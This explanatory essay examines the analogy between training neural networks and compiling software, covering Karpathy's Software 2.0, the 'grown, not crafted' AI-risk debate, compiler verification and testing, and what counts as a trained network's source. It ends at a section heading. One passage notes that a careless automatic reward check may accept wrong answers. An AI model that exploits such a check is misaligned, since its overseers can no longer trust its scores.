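# The compiler analogy for neural network training

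## The claim that training is a kind of compiling

The compiler analogy treats the training of a neural network as a form of compilation. A compiler turns a program that people can read into machine code that almost nobody reads, and training turns data into a long list of numbers that nobody can read at sight. Software engineers have used the comparison since at least 2017 to explain how machine learning changes their work. The analogy also comes up in disputes about the risks of artificial intelligence. Some critics argue that developers cannot control systems whose inner workings they neither wrote nor understand. One possible reply, based on the analogy, is that nobody writes or reads the machine code of a word processor, yet few people think word processors are out of control.

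### Source code, compilers and binaries

Programmers write software as source code, which is text in a language such as C++ or Rust. One line might tell the computer to multiply a price by 1.2 and store the result as the total. A processor can run only machine code, a series of numeric codes for very small steps, such as copying a number from memory, multiplying two numbers, or jumping to another step if a result is zero. A compiler is a program that translates source code into machine code, and its output is called the binary.

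The programmer kripken (2026) uses a chess engine as an example. Its developers might write a rule that values a knight at three points and a rook at five, and a compiler then turns their source code into the binary that the processor runs. Someone who wants to know why the engine gave up a rook for a knight looks up the rule in the source code. The binary contains the same rule, but without names or comments, and hardly anyone would look for it there.

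### Networks, weights and gradient descent

A neural network runs as a program on ordinary hardware, but what it does depends mostly on a large set of numbers called weights. The network takes numbers as input, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products, typically sets negative sums to zero, and repeats this through many layers to produce an output. Developers choose the arrangement of the layers, called the architecture, and training sets the weights.

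To train a network, developers need examples of what they want and a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and outputs *w* times its input, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. If the loss is the squared error, it equals (2*w* − 6)². When *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the loss is 16. The slope of the loss, 4(2*w* − 6), is then −16, so raising *w* slightly will lower the loss. Gradient descent moves *w* a small way in that direction. With a step of one tenth of the slope, *w* goes from 1 to 2.6 and the loss falls to 0.64. The next step takes *w* to 2.92 and the loss to about 0.03. Further steps bring *w* arbitrarily close to 3, a value that no developer wrote into the network.

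Large networks are trained the same way, but with billions of weights at once. For a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, the desired output is at first the next word of some existing text. Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, compares the weights to knobs, like a shower's temperature control, that the training program turns a little after each error. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

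### Karpathy's mapping

The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy made the comparison with compiling explicit in *Software 2.0* (2017). In ordinary programming, which he calls Software 1.0, people write source code and a compiler turns it into a binary that does useful work. In Software 2.0, he wrote, the source code most often consists of a dataset that defines the desirable behaviour and an architecture that gives a rough skeleton of the program, with the weights left to be filled in. Training compiles the dataset into the binary, which is the final network. In the one-weight example, the source is the pair (2, 6) together with the form "*w* times the input", and the binary is the number 3.

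In Karpathy's view, the people who collect, clean and label data become the programmers, while a smaller group maintains the training code. When a network fails on some rare case, the team adds more labelled examples of that case and trains again, rather than repairing the weights directly. He imagined a counterpart to GitHub, the site where programmers share code, in which the repositories would be datasets and each recorded change would be an edit to the labels. He thought no human writes the weights themselves because there are too many and because coding in weights, which he had tried, is hard. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that leading language models can now write the weights of small game-playing networks directly.

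Karpathy listed as a drawback that large networks work well but it is very hard to tell how. He expected many fields to face a choice between a model they understand that is right 90% of the time and one they don't that is right 99% of the time. Networks can also "silently fail", for instance by absorbing a bias in their training data that nobody notices. He claimed that networks are easier to check in one respect, because they use only a few basic operations, so engineers who want guarantees have only a few routines to get right, above all matrix multiplication. But that guarantee covers only the arithmetic, and a network that multiplies every matrix correctly can still mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign.

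The essay also describes training in a second way, which is hard to reconcile with the first. Karpathy wrote that developers state a goal, the architecture marks off a region in the space of possible programs, and training searches that region for a program that works. A compiler does not need to search for a working program, because the programmer has already supplied one. Much of the later disagreement depends on which description a reader takes literally.

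Boykis (2017) objected a month after Karpathy's essay, arguing that the best way to understand software is to know how people wrote it and to have the source code so that one can change it. Karpathy's picture has nevertheless stayed in use. *Wasted large language models* (Husom, Nylund and Prillard, 2026), a paper about the environmental impact of AI, still describes a language model as low-level instructions that people cannot read, produced from training data and a learning algorithm.

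### "Grown, not crafted"

In the dispute over AI risk, some writers start from the same facts but use the metaphor of growing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who believe that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, titled the second chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) "Grown, Not Crafted". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) compares training an AI to growing a plant, where the gardener provides water, soil and sunlight but needs to know very little about DNA.

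Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the objection that engineers wrote the code. In *Why does gradient descent matter?*, part of the book's online supplement, they agree that AI researchers write normal, readable code, but say that this code adjusts the numbers that make up the AI. When developers want a new ability, they get whatever mostly working answer a simple optimiser happened to find, not one an engineer chose. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Its builders, they write, could have explained what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence what would happen if you changed one.

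People with different views of the danger use the metaphor too. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, credits his colleague Chris Olah with saying that generative AI systems are grown more than they are built. Amodei points out that a video game character speaks a line because a human programmed it in, whereas developers of a language model set only the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm. Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, which urges realism about how explainable these systems can ever be, calls neural networks the result of human action but not of human design.

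Brendan Dixon, a software architect, rejected the metaphor of growing an AI in *Fearing the Terminator* (Mind Matters, 2025). He says engineers instead guide a set of internal values through a "well-defined process" that extracts correlations from text. He concedes Yudkowsky's point that engineers do not know what these values mean and cannot say which of them led to a particular output, so the two sides agree on most of the facts about training. Dixon mainly objects to the idea that training could produce a mind with goals of its own, because he thinks correlations between fragments of words can never amount to meaning. Whether or not he is right about that, a well-defined process can have a result that nobody foresaw, and he gives no separate argument that training doesn't.

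*The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist about AI, contains a version of the defence that is closer to compiling. The pessimist tells the optimist "You didn't build that", on the grounds that gradient descent does all the engineering. The optimist replies that we specify the training distribution and delegate the details of fitting it to a suitable architecture. Programmers delegate to compilers in much the same way. Trott, who has used the growing metaphor himself, ultimately prefers to use no metaphor. He writes that engineers know what they train a model to do and how they train it, but they don't always know why it also does other things, or how it does them.

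Oliver Steele writes in *Reading Made-Up Minds*, "Learning is a compiler whose source is data", though he adds that this source never existed as program text. He notes that the raw contents of a compiled program look as meaningless as a network's weights, yet nobody concludes that ordinary software can only be grown and never written. He accepts that nobody can write the weights by hand, but disagrees that this makes them impossible to understand. Engineers who lack the source of a binary use decompilers, tools that reconstruct readable code, and he thinks researchers have begun to do the same for networks. He also describes crude ways of editing a trained network. But his argument is about readability, and someone could accept all of it and still doubt that the people who assembled the data control what the network does.

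### The argument in premises

Using the analogy in the risk dispute requires the claim that a trained network is no more ungoverned than ordinary software, which is stronger than Steele's claim. No published source appears to give the full argument for this stronger claim, so the version below is a reconstruction.

1. Almost nobody reads the binaries of the software they rely on, and we do not call that software ungoverned on this account.
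2. We count a binary as governed because a defined procedure derives it from something people wrote.
3. A defined procedure, training, likewise derives a network's weights from things people wrote or chose: the data, the architecture and the training code.
4. So a trained network is as governed as a binary.

The closest scholarly argument is in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018), where Kroll disputes the view that software makes important decisions inscrutable. He argues that people design software systems for a purpose and can always understand them at a higher level, through their designs, goals and outward behaviour. However, Kroll is defending the possibility of understanding, which is not the subject of the conclusion above.

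The first premise is hard to dispute. The second is the weak point as it stands, because its requirements for the procedure are too loose. A program could scramble a chess engine's source code with a fixed cipher and send the result to the processor as if it were machine code. This procedure is completely defined, and it derives the output from something people wrote. But the processor would most likely crash, and whatever it did would have nothing to do with chess, so nobody would say that the source governed the output. The source does govern a real binary, because the compiler preserves the source's meaning, and for some compilers there is a mathematical proof of this.

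The scrambling program also bears on an objection to premise 3. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), machine learning breaks the assumption that a program's machine code is the deterministic output of a disclosed source. To rebuild a network exactly, an outsider would need the data, the training code, all the settings, the random starting values and the software versions, down to details of how the machine rounds its numbers. An outsider with only the weights or only the dataset cannot even verify that the disclosed training procedure produced the weights. This matters a great deal to anyone who wants to audit a network's origin, though there is a separate dispute about which of these ingredients count as source. It doesn't settle whether the network is governed, since the scrambling program gives the same output every time.

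### Three questions

The analogy conflates three questions that can have different answers for the same software: who wrote it, who can read it, and whether it is governed. "Governed" here means that something people wrote and can check determines what the software does, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

An ordinary binary does badly on the first two, since no person wrote it and very few can read it, but its source fixes what it does, and people can check the source. This is true even of a program with a bug. If an invoice total is wrong because a programmer typed 1.2 where the tax rate called for 1.25, the program still follows its source, and someone can find the line and correct it. If a company loses the source of an old program, people did write something that fixed the program's behaviour, but nobody can check it, so the program no longer counts as governed until someone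 recovers the source or an equivalent. Deep Blue, as Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, does well on all three.

Something can be regulated by law without being governed in this sense. A commenter on *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* distinguishes engineered things whose behavior we can readily explain, such as bridges and the Linux kernel (the core of a widely used operating system), from those whose behavior we can't, such as plant cultivars, most medicines and trained networks. Governments regulate medicines heavily, and trials can show that a drug is safe enough to sell, but no document that people wrote determines what the drug does in the body.

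The two sides are largely addressing different questions. Dixon's "well-defined process" mainly answers the first question, and Steele's decompilers answer the second. Yudkowsky and Soares answer both by saying that nobody chose the numbers and nobody understands them, and they infer that engineers have little power over the result. The example of the binary shows that this inference needs a further step, because people can control software even when nobody has written or read its machine code. The example shows only that this is possible. Whether it is true of networks depends on what training carries over from the data to the weights.

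### Programs and networks compared by what people do with them

In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming* (2020), Tomas Petricek suggests a way to find out where programs and networks really differ. He borrows it from the physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that a concept is just the set of operations we use to work with it. On this view, length measured with a ruler and length measured by the travel time of light are different concepts. Petricek looks at four operations that people perform with programs.

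Running a trained neural network is much like running an ordinary program, because in both cases a machine takes some inputs and works through a long sequence of instructions. The two are built differently, since a programmer writes the program's logic while training adjusts the network's numbers to fit sample data.

The difference in how well people can understand ordinary programs and neural networks is less clear-cut. An ordinary program can be too large for any one person to grasp, but someone can study the code or ask the people who wrote it. Petricek draws here on a paper by Florian Boge and Paul Grünke, who compared computer simulations with neural networks in particle physics. A person can follow either kind of program step by step, but doing so helps them understand very little. The network differs in that the number of paths data can take through it grows exponentially with the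 number of layers, and no person chose its weights. Someone knows, or once knew, why each constant in an ordinary program is there, whereas explaining a single weight would require going back through the entire learning process.

The last operation is verifying. People can prove that an ordinary program matches its specification, an explicit statement of what it should do, though the proof may take a lot of work. Petricek writes that one can verify that a network passes numbers through its layers correctly, but that proving anything about what it actually does is tricky. Karpathy's guarantee about matrix multiplication has the same limit.

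Petricek compares networks with programs that people write by hand. The compiler analogy instead compares a network's weights with a compiled binary, which removes some of the contrast. A machine constructs both, neither makes sense to someone who simply opens the file, and an engineer who wants to understand the behaviour of either will probably go back to what the machine started from. But the source of the chess engine contains the rule about knights and rooks, which covers every possible position, while a dataset of chess games contains only positions and the moves that players made in them. The dataset may well be enough for a network to learn to play superbly, but it doesn't specify what to do in a position nobody has recorded. Verification differs for the same reason. An engineer can check a binary against its source for every input, at least in principle, whereas a dataset gives the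 right answer only for the examples in it.

The standard reply to the argument is that a compiler preserves the meaning of its source on every input the language defines, while gradient descent only lowers a loss on sampled data. People may therefore have written or chosen everything that went into training without determining what the network does on other inputs.

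## What a compiler guarantees

The reply relies on a strong claim about compilers, which researchers have proved for at least one realistic C compiler, apart from some components that they name. Developers of most other compilers try to meet the same standard by testing and by checking individual translations, and they still regularly find bugs.

### From source code to machine code

Suppose a C program contains the line `total = price * 2 + fee`, where all three variables are unsigned 32-bit integers. The compiler first parses the line into a tree that shows what each operation applies to. In C, multiplication comes before addition, so a price of 10 and a fee of 3 give 23. If the parser grouped the expression as `price * (2 + fee)`, the result would be 50, and the later steps would accurately translate the wrong calculation.

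Next, the compiler rewrites the tree in an intermediate form, a simpler language in which each instruction does one small thing. The line becomes one instruction that multiplies and puts the result in a temporary variable, one that adds, and one that stores the sum in `total`. Compilers for different languages can share components by using the same intermediate form. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) explains that the Rust compiler takes a program through two intermediate forms of its own and then translates it into the one that LLVM uses. LLVM is an open-source collection of compiler components that is also used to compile C, C++ and Swift.

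A series of optimisation passes then makes the program faster or smaller. One pass might replace the multiplication by 2 with a left shift, which moves every binary digit one place to the left. Another might delete a calculation whose result the program never uses. Finally, the compiler chooses machine instructions, assigns the temporary variables to registers (the few storage slots inside the processor), and writes out the numeric codes.

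A compiler's passes may rearrange or drop many of the calculations the programmer wrote, but each pass must preserve the program's observable behavior.

### Semantic preservation

Xavier Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009) defines this requirement precisely. The paper describes CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C that comes with a correctness proof. Coq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, has checked every step of that proof.

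Leroy defines the behaviour of a program as what its user or the outside world can observe. A program can finish, run forever, or "go wrong" by attempting an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. Its behaviour also includes the sequence of inputs and outputs. It doesn't include the running time or the values of internal variables, so a compiler may change those.

Leroy considers the simplest requirement, that the source and compiled programs have exactly the same behaviours, too strong. The C language doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so if one part prints "a" and another prints "b", the source allows both "ab" and "ba", but the compiled program may only ever print one of them. A compiler may also delete a division by zero whose result is never used, so the compiled program runs normally where the source would have gone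 wrong.

He therefore uses a weaker definition, in which *S* ⇓ *B* means that program *S* can run with behaviour *B*:

*S* is safe ⇒ for every behaviour *B*, if *C* ⇓ *B* then *S* ⇓ *B*

If a source program is safe, meaning that none of its possible behaviours goes wrong through undefined behaviour, the compiled program can do only what the source allows. For deterministic languages, such as those CompCert translates between, this is equivalent to an easier condition to prove: if the source runs with behaviour *B*, and *B* is not a case of going wrong, then the compiled program also runs with behaviour *B*. The proof covers every source program that CompCert accepts and every input they might receive, without relying on a sample of either.

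CompCert may refuse to compile a program. Leroy points out that a compiler could satisfy CompCert's correctness theorem by refusing every program, although such a compiler would be useless. The theorem only rules out silent errors, in which the compiler reports success but produces a wrong binary.

Anything that people prove about the observable behaviour of the source also holds for the binary. If engineers prove that the source of a flight-control program never commands the rudder beyond 30 degrees, the compiled program won't either. But they have to prove it about the source first. CompCert would translate the invoice program with the mistyped tax rate into a binary that charges the wrong tax, and the theorem would still be true.

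### Two optimisations

The left shift in the first example is correct for every unsigned 32-bit number. C defines unsigned 32-bit arithmetic to wrap around at 2³², so `x * 2` is the remainder when 2*x* is divided by 2³². The shift moves each binary digit of *x* one place to the left, which doubles its value, and fills the empty place on the right with a zero. If the leftmost digit was a 1, it would now be worth 2³², but it no longer fits and is dropped, which subtracts 2³². So the two results always agree. For *x* = 3,000,000,000, both are 6,000,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = 1,705,032,704. A computer could also confirm this by trying all 2³² inputs, but the argument about digits also works for 64-bit numbers, which have far too many inputs to try.

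In the second optimisation, a C compiler may replace the test `x + 1 > x` with "true" when *x* is a signed 32-bit integer. "True" is the right answer for every value of *x* except the largest, 2,147,483,647. On common hardware, adding 1 to that value wraps round to −2,147,483,648, which would make the test false. But the C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so for that input the source is not safe and the compiled program has no correct behaviour to depart from.

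In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) noted that the Intel compiler, GCC (a widely used open-source compiler) and LLVM all evaluated `(x+1)>x` as true while also evaluating the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. The C standard permits both results.

The same replacement would be an error in CompCert. CompCert translates Clight, a version of C that defines the result of signed overflow, so the compiler must preserve the meaning of a program that overflows. A compiler's guarantee therefore depends on whether and how the source language defines cases like overflow.

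### How the proof works and what it leaves out

CompCert translates a program in 14 passes through eight intermediate languages. Leroy gave each language a formal semantics, a mathematical account of what every instruction does. He could then prove separately that each pass preserves the program's meaning, because passes that each preserve meaning also preserve it when run in sequence.

Leroy's main example is register allocation. Suppose a function calculates *a* from its inputs, calculates *b* from *a*, and returns *b*. It doesn't use *a* after calculating *b*, so the compiler can put both in the same register. To prove this safe, Leroy requires a temporary variable to have the same value as its assigned register only while the program may still read that variable. Requiring this of every variable at all times would fail as soon as *b* overwrites *a*, even though the translation is correct.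 He then shows, for each kind of instruction, that if the required values match before the two programs execute it, they match afterwards, and that both programs produce the same inputs and outputs. If the values match at the start, they therefore match throughout the run.

CompCert's Coq development took about three person-years and is 42,000 lines long, roughly three quarters of which are the correctness proof. On a small set of test programs, CompCert's output ran 12% slower on average than GCC's at optimisation level 2.

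Users still have to trust some things that the proof doesn't cover. The proof starts after parsing and stops before the assembler and linker, the tools that produce the final file. It also assumes that the formal semantics of Clight and of the processor's instructions are right. Coq itself might contain a mistake, although Leroy considers this the least of the worries. Finally, other software, including another compiler, has to turn CompCert into an executable program, and a bug in that software could invalidate the guarantee.

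Leroy thought the formal semantics were perhaps the most delicate issue, since no proof can show that a mathematical definition of C agrees with the written standard and with what programmers expect. He suggested expert review, testing, and comparison with independently developed definitions.

### Testing compilers that have no proof

Most programmers use compilers that have not been proved correct. Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for bugs in C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. Each program printed a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables. If a program's checksum differed between compilers, at least one compiler was wrong, and a majority vote usually showed which.

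Comparing compilers' results on random programs only works if each program has a single correct result. The C standard of 1999 lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where a compiler may choose between several options. If a program depended on one of these, two correct compilers could give different results. Much of the complexity of Csmith, a random program generator, comes from avoiding such programs. It analyses the code as it generates it and adds checks that run with the program.

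The researchers reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority, meaning they would delay a release until they had fixed them. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. One version of GCC miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so that it returned true. Two of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM appeared even with optimisation turned off.

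"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports that the most common cause of the wrong-code bugs it examined closely was a faulty check of whether an optimisation was safe. For example, a compiler can shorten "*x* equals 0 or *x* is less than 5" to "*x* is less than 5", because 0 is less than 5. LLVM wrongly shortened "*x* equals 0 or *x* is less than −3" in the same way. It had compared 0 and −3 as unsigned numbers, which turns a 32-bit −3 into 4,294,967,293, so the check found that 0 was smaller. When *x* is 0, the original test is true but the shortened one is false.

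CompCert did much better. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that made it silently produce wrong code, all in steps that ran before the proved part of the compiler. They also found that its formal description of the processor lacked a limit on the size of one number in an instruction. CompCert relied on the assembler to reject numbers that were too large, which it did. Both problems were in places that Leroy had listed as unproved. CompCert's developers then extended the proof to cover more of the early steps. The researchers tested this newer version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong code. This is good evidence that the proof accounts for the difference, since they found bugs in the optimisation passes of every other compiler they tested, though random testing can't show that no bugs remain.

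### Checking one translation at a time

LLVM contains about 2.6 million lines of C++, and proving all of it correct is still impractical, according to *Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021). The paper's tool, also called Alive2, instead uses translation validation. It takes a function before and after an optimisation and tries to prove that this particular change was allowed. The check doesn't depend on how the compiler produced its output, so it would work equally well on machine code found by random search or on the output of a compiler that had learned from examples.

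Alive2 checks a property called refinement, which is close to Leroy's definition. If the original function returns a well-defined value for some input, the new one must return the same value. If the original has undefined behaviour for that input, the new one may do anything. Lopes and Regehr explain in the blog post *Alive2 Part 1* that they don't require the two functions to be equivalent because compilers often change the meaning of code, "but in allowed ways".

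Alive2 translates both functions into logical formulas and passes them to a solver, a program that searches for an input for which the new function breaks these rules. If the solver finds one, that input is a concrete example of the bug. If it shows that none exists, the optimisation was correct for that function, within the limits the researchers set. The main limit is that Alive2 checks loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions.

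Lopes and colleagues ran Alive2 on LLVM's own test suite, which LLVM almost always passed. Alive2 flagged 121 apparent violations, some of them due to its own faults. The researchers reported 47 new bugs, of which 28 had been fixed by the time they published. Alive2 had more trouble with larger programs. In the database program SQLite, the researchers tried to check about 12,200 changes that LLVM made to functions, counting each step that altered a function as a separate change. Alive2 validated 2,314 of these changes, about a fifth, and found 38 violations. It ran out of time or memory on 2,202, and another 7,543 involved features that it didn't support. It also missed seven of 36 known LLVM bugs that the researchers picked at random.

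LLVM developers now widely use Alive2 to check new optimisations before accepting them, according to Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*. However, Alive2 still runs out of time on complicated arithmetic, and it checks one size of number at a time, so a proof for 32-bit integers doesn't cover 64-bit ones. The paper's tool, Trivet, has a language model write the missing proofs, or propose inputs that show an optimisation is wrong. Lean, a proof checker similar to Coq, then checks the result, so nobody needs to trust the language model. In tests, Trivet proved all 74 correct optimisations and refuted 73 of the 74 incorrect ones. These were small code fragments with at most simple loops, and checking whole programs this way would be a much larger task.

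Developers still find ordinary compiler bugs. Tan and colleagues count at least 124 that LLVM's developers fixed between July 2024 and September 2026 and that could plausibly have produced wrong code from Rust programs. Existing programs rarely triggered them by accident. The researchers took 13 programs written for SP1, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, and compiled them with and without known bugs in LLVM and the Rust compiler. In 447 of 552 comparisons, the two binaries were identical byte for byte. In the other 105, they either differed only in layout or gave the same output on every input the researchers tried.

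### Where binaries depart from what programmers expect

Defenders of the analogy can argue that people rely on software from compilers that no one has proved correct, that contain hundreds of known and unknown bugs, and whose translations even a specialised tool often cannot check. If software compiled this way can still count as governed, perhaps exact preservation of meaning is too much to ask of neural networks.

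The defender can also point to undefined behaviour, where the compiler works as designed but programmers still don't get what they meant. Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2013), in *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems*, studied safety checks that compilers delete. One common check adds a length to a memory address and tests whether the sum is smaller than the original address, to catch lengths so large that the sum wraps round. But C leaves such an overflow undefined, so GCC treats the test as always false and removes it, which can leave the program open to attack.

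Wang and colleagues tried six checks of this kind on twelve compilers. The newest tested versions of eight compilers deleted the check `x + 100 < x` for a signed integer, and a 2001 version of GCC had already done so. The researchers estimated that 40% of the 8,575 Debian Linux packages containing C or C++ code had code that compilers could delete this way. Programmers called the deletions baffling, and compiler writers replied that the standard allowed them and that programmers should fix their code.

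In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a case in which a binary contains something that its source does not. The C compiler was itself written in C and compiled its own source. Thompson changed that source so that whenever the compiler compiled the Unix login program, it added code to accept a second password that he knew. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another change that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled itself. He could then compile this version once, install the binary, and delete both changes from the source. The installed compiler would still insert them into every new copy compiled from the clean source, and the login program would accept his password "with no trace in source anywhere".

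Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect people from untrusted software. A correctness proof doesn't fully remove this risk, since an attacker could tamper with the compiler that builds CompCert.

### Errors and documented gaps

In each of these cases, the compiler's output departs from its source or from what programmers expect, but people can identify the departure by consulting something that others had written beforehand. The rules of C determine whether 1 is greater than 255, so the GCC developers had no reason to debate whether the compiler had found a reasonable alternative. Thompson made the same point about his own attack: "If this were not deliberate, it would be called a compiler 'bug.'" The login program's source accepts one password and its binary accepts two, so the binary is wrong, even if the discrepancy might be hard to discover.

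The deleted safety checks are different, because the compiler made no error. Wang and colleagues write that such deletions are legal. The binary does something the programmer didn't intend, but the standard states which operations have no defined result, so a programmer can avoid them, for example by comparing *x* with the largest integer before adding 1 to it. The researchers also built STACK, a tool that searches programs for checks that compilers may delete, and developers confirmed and fixed 160 new bugs that it found. Both the programmer's precaution and the tool depend on knowing which behaviour the standard defines.

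This answer depends on how good the written definition is. Lopes and colleagues found that the manual for LLVM's intermediate form was vague about how one instruction, which chooses between two values, should treat the result of certain undefined operations. There were at least five possible meanings, and different parts of LLVM used several of them, which led to wrong binaries in real programs. Until the developers agreed on one meaning, nobody could say which part was at fault. Lopes and colleagues wanted LLVM to follow one definition consistently, even if it wasn't theirs, and they helped the developers choose one and fix both the manual and the code.

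Compilers don't need to be perfect or completely proven correct for people to trust them in practice, but that trust depends on a definition of what counts as a mistake. If two compilers give different results for a program that has only one meaning under the C standard, at least one of them is wrong. Two networks trained on the same photographs, however, can disagree about a new one without either contradicting the data.

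## What counts as the source code of a trained network

A compiler bug is a mismatch between a binary and its source, so anyone who claims that training has mistranslated something has to say what the source is. The five plausible candidates are the training code, the architecture, the dataset, the loss or reward, and a written description of how the finished network should behave. To count as source code, a candidate should be something that people wrote and can check, and it should determine what the network does on inputs that nobody has tried.

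### The training code and the architecture

Training code is ordinary source code and can be very short. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights. Students can learn how those lines work. The code for a large language model is longer, but people wrote it too, and others can review it.

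The code contains almost nothing about the objects, however. Developers who run the same 100 lines on labelled photographs of dogs get a network that tells breeds apart, and on labelled X-rays they may get one that finds fractures. Lillicrap and Kording argue that most of the information in a working network has to come from the world, because much of the world doesn't follow from short rules. Their example is that adults know balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and they are red in a famous song. Three rules are enough for unbeatable play at tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go well. Researchers also can't readily shrink networks that classify everyday photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people can't make sense of the smaller versions either.

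The training code therefore looks more like the compiler than the source, but the comparison isn't exact. The Open Source Initiative maintains a widely used definition of open-source software, which has never required programmers to publish their compilers, yet it asks AI developers to publish their training code. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that training code has no equivalent of the standards that compilers follow, such as ANSI C. Two versions of the training code can therefore produce different networks from the same dataset without either being wrong.

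Some of the same code defines the architecture, which fixes part of how the network handles every input. The one-weight network described earlier outputs *w* times its input, so its developers know before training that it will output 0 for an input of 0, whatever the value of *w*. But a network with billions of weights can compute such a wide range of functions that its architecture excludes little that anyone cares about. Architectures also don't differ much between projects. Karpathy wrote in 2017 that they were increasingly becoming a standard commodity (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2022).

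### The dataset

Andrea Pappacoda (2025), a developer of the Debian operating system, matches source code with training data, the compiler with the neural network, and the resulting program with the resulting model in the slides *Why you cannot "apt install" an LLM (yet)*. This comparison treats only the data as the source, whereas Karpathy included both the data and the architecture.

The dataset is far larger than the other candidates. According to Pappacoda, the original dataset for GPT-2, a language model from 2019, is 40 GB, while Debian's largest package is 1 GB. At about six characters per word, 40 GB is between six and seven billion words, which would take about fifty years to read at 250 words a minute, day and night. Developers train current models on far more text.

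Almost none of the people who wrote the text used in the first stage of a language model's training were trying to specify a model. They wrote to sell a car, argue about a film or explain a recipe, and developers collected what they wrote. The developers' own contribution to this text is mostly to choose what to include. People do write some other data specifically for training, including the labels on photographs and the sample answers that developers use in later stages.

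A person can read any single item in a dataset, but Lillicrap and Kording note that someone who heard the contents and label of every image read aloud still wouldn't meaningfully understand the whole. Looking up individual items doesn't help much either, because a chess network's choice of move may depend a little on thousands of recorded games rather than on any one in particular.

Boykis objected in 2017 that Karpathy's picture left out the human judgement that goes into data. She divided the work into collecting data, cleaning it, selecting features (the properties of the data that the network will use), designing the network, training it and evaluating it. She thought a computer could really take over only the design and the training. She also wrote that a network can't create or clean its initial data or interpret its own output. That is no longer true as stated, since developers now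 use language models to filter training text and even to write some of it. But people still decide what the filter should remove and whether the results are good enough. Her objection also suggests that the source code could be the rules developers use to collect, filter and label data. These rules are much shorter than the data, and people wrote them specifically to shape the network.

How far even a well-chosen dataset determines the network's behaviour on inputs outside it depends on gradient descent.

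### The loss or the reward

The loss is usually a short formula that engineers choose. For a language model in its first stage of training, the loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the word that comes next. Anyone who knows some mathematics can read the formula, but by itself it determines almost nothing about the trained network, because it only scores the network against data that someone has to supply.

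A reward can express more of what the developers want than a dataset can. In reinforcement learning, the network makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. To train a network to sort lists of numbers, developers could use a dataset of unsorted lists paired with sorted ones. They could instead write a reward program that checks that each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it, and that the output contains exactly the same numbers as the input. This check takes a few lines of readable code and defines success for every possible list.

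When Karpathy returned to his idea in November 2025, he gave such objectives a central place. In *Verifiability*, Karpathy (2025) writes that in the 1980s the best predictor of computing's effect on a job was its "specifiability", meaning whether the job consisted of following an algorithm that someone could easily spell out. For AI, he thinks the best predictor is whether a task is verifiable. In a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he says that programmers specify an objective, such as classification accuracy or a reward function, then use gradient descent to search for a network that does well on it. A network can practise a task if it can start again after each attempt, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic score for each.

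Karpathy described training in two ways in 2017. The 2025 passage keeps one of them, the search for a program, but has programmers supply an objective instead of a dataset. This makes the source more like a specification, since the check for sorted lists applies even to lists that appear in no dataset. It also makes training less like compiling. Source code for sorting contains a procedure that a compiler translates, such as repeatedly swapping neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. The check contains no sorting procedure for an ordinary compiler to translate.

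Karpathy noted in December 2025, as Willison also records, that training against automatically checkable rewards had become a major new stage for language models that year. He observed that the models "spontaneously develop strategies that look like 'reasoning'", such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations. Nobody has to write those strategies into the reward. But developers add this stage after earlier ones, so the reward adjusts a network that a huge dataset has already shaped. A check affects training only through the attempts the network makes, and a careless check may accept wrong answers. Many qualities people want in an assistant, such as tact, have no reliable automatic check.

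### A written description

Developers can also describe in ordinary language how a model should behave, and both OpenAI and Anthropic publish such descriptions. People write them deliberately, and they are the closest thing to a statement of what the developers want. They are also short enough for one person to read.

A document describing how an assistant should behave has no effect on the weights unless developers use it to produce training examples or rewards, and even then the network may not learn exactly what it says. The document also leaves a lot to interpretation. Two careful readers could agree that an assistant should be honest but disagree about whether it may keep a surprise party secret. The nearest equivalent in ordinary software is a requirements document, which programmers read before they write the source code but which the compiler never receives.

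### The preferred form for modification

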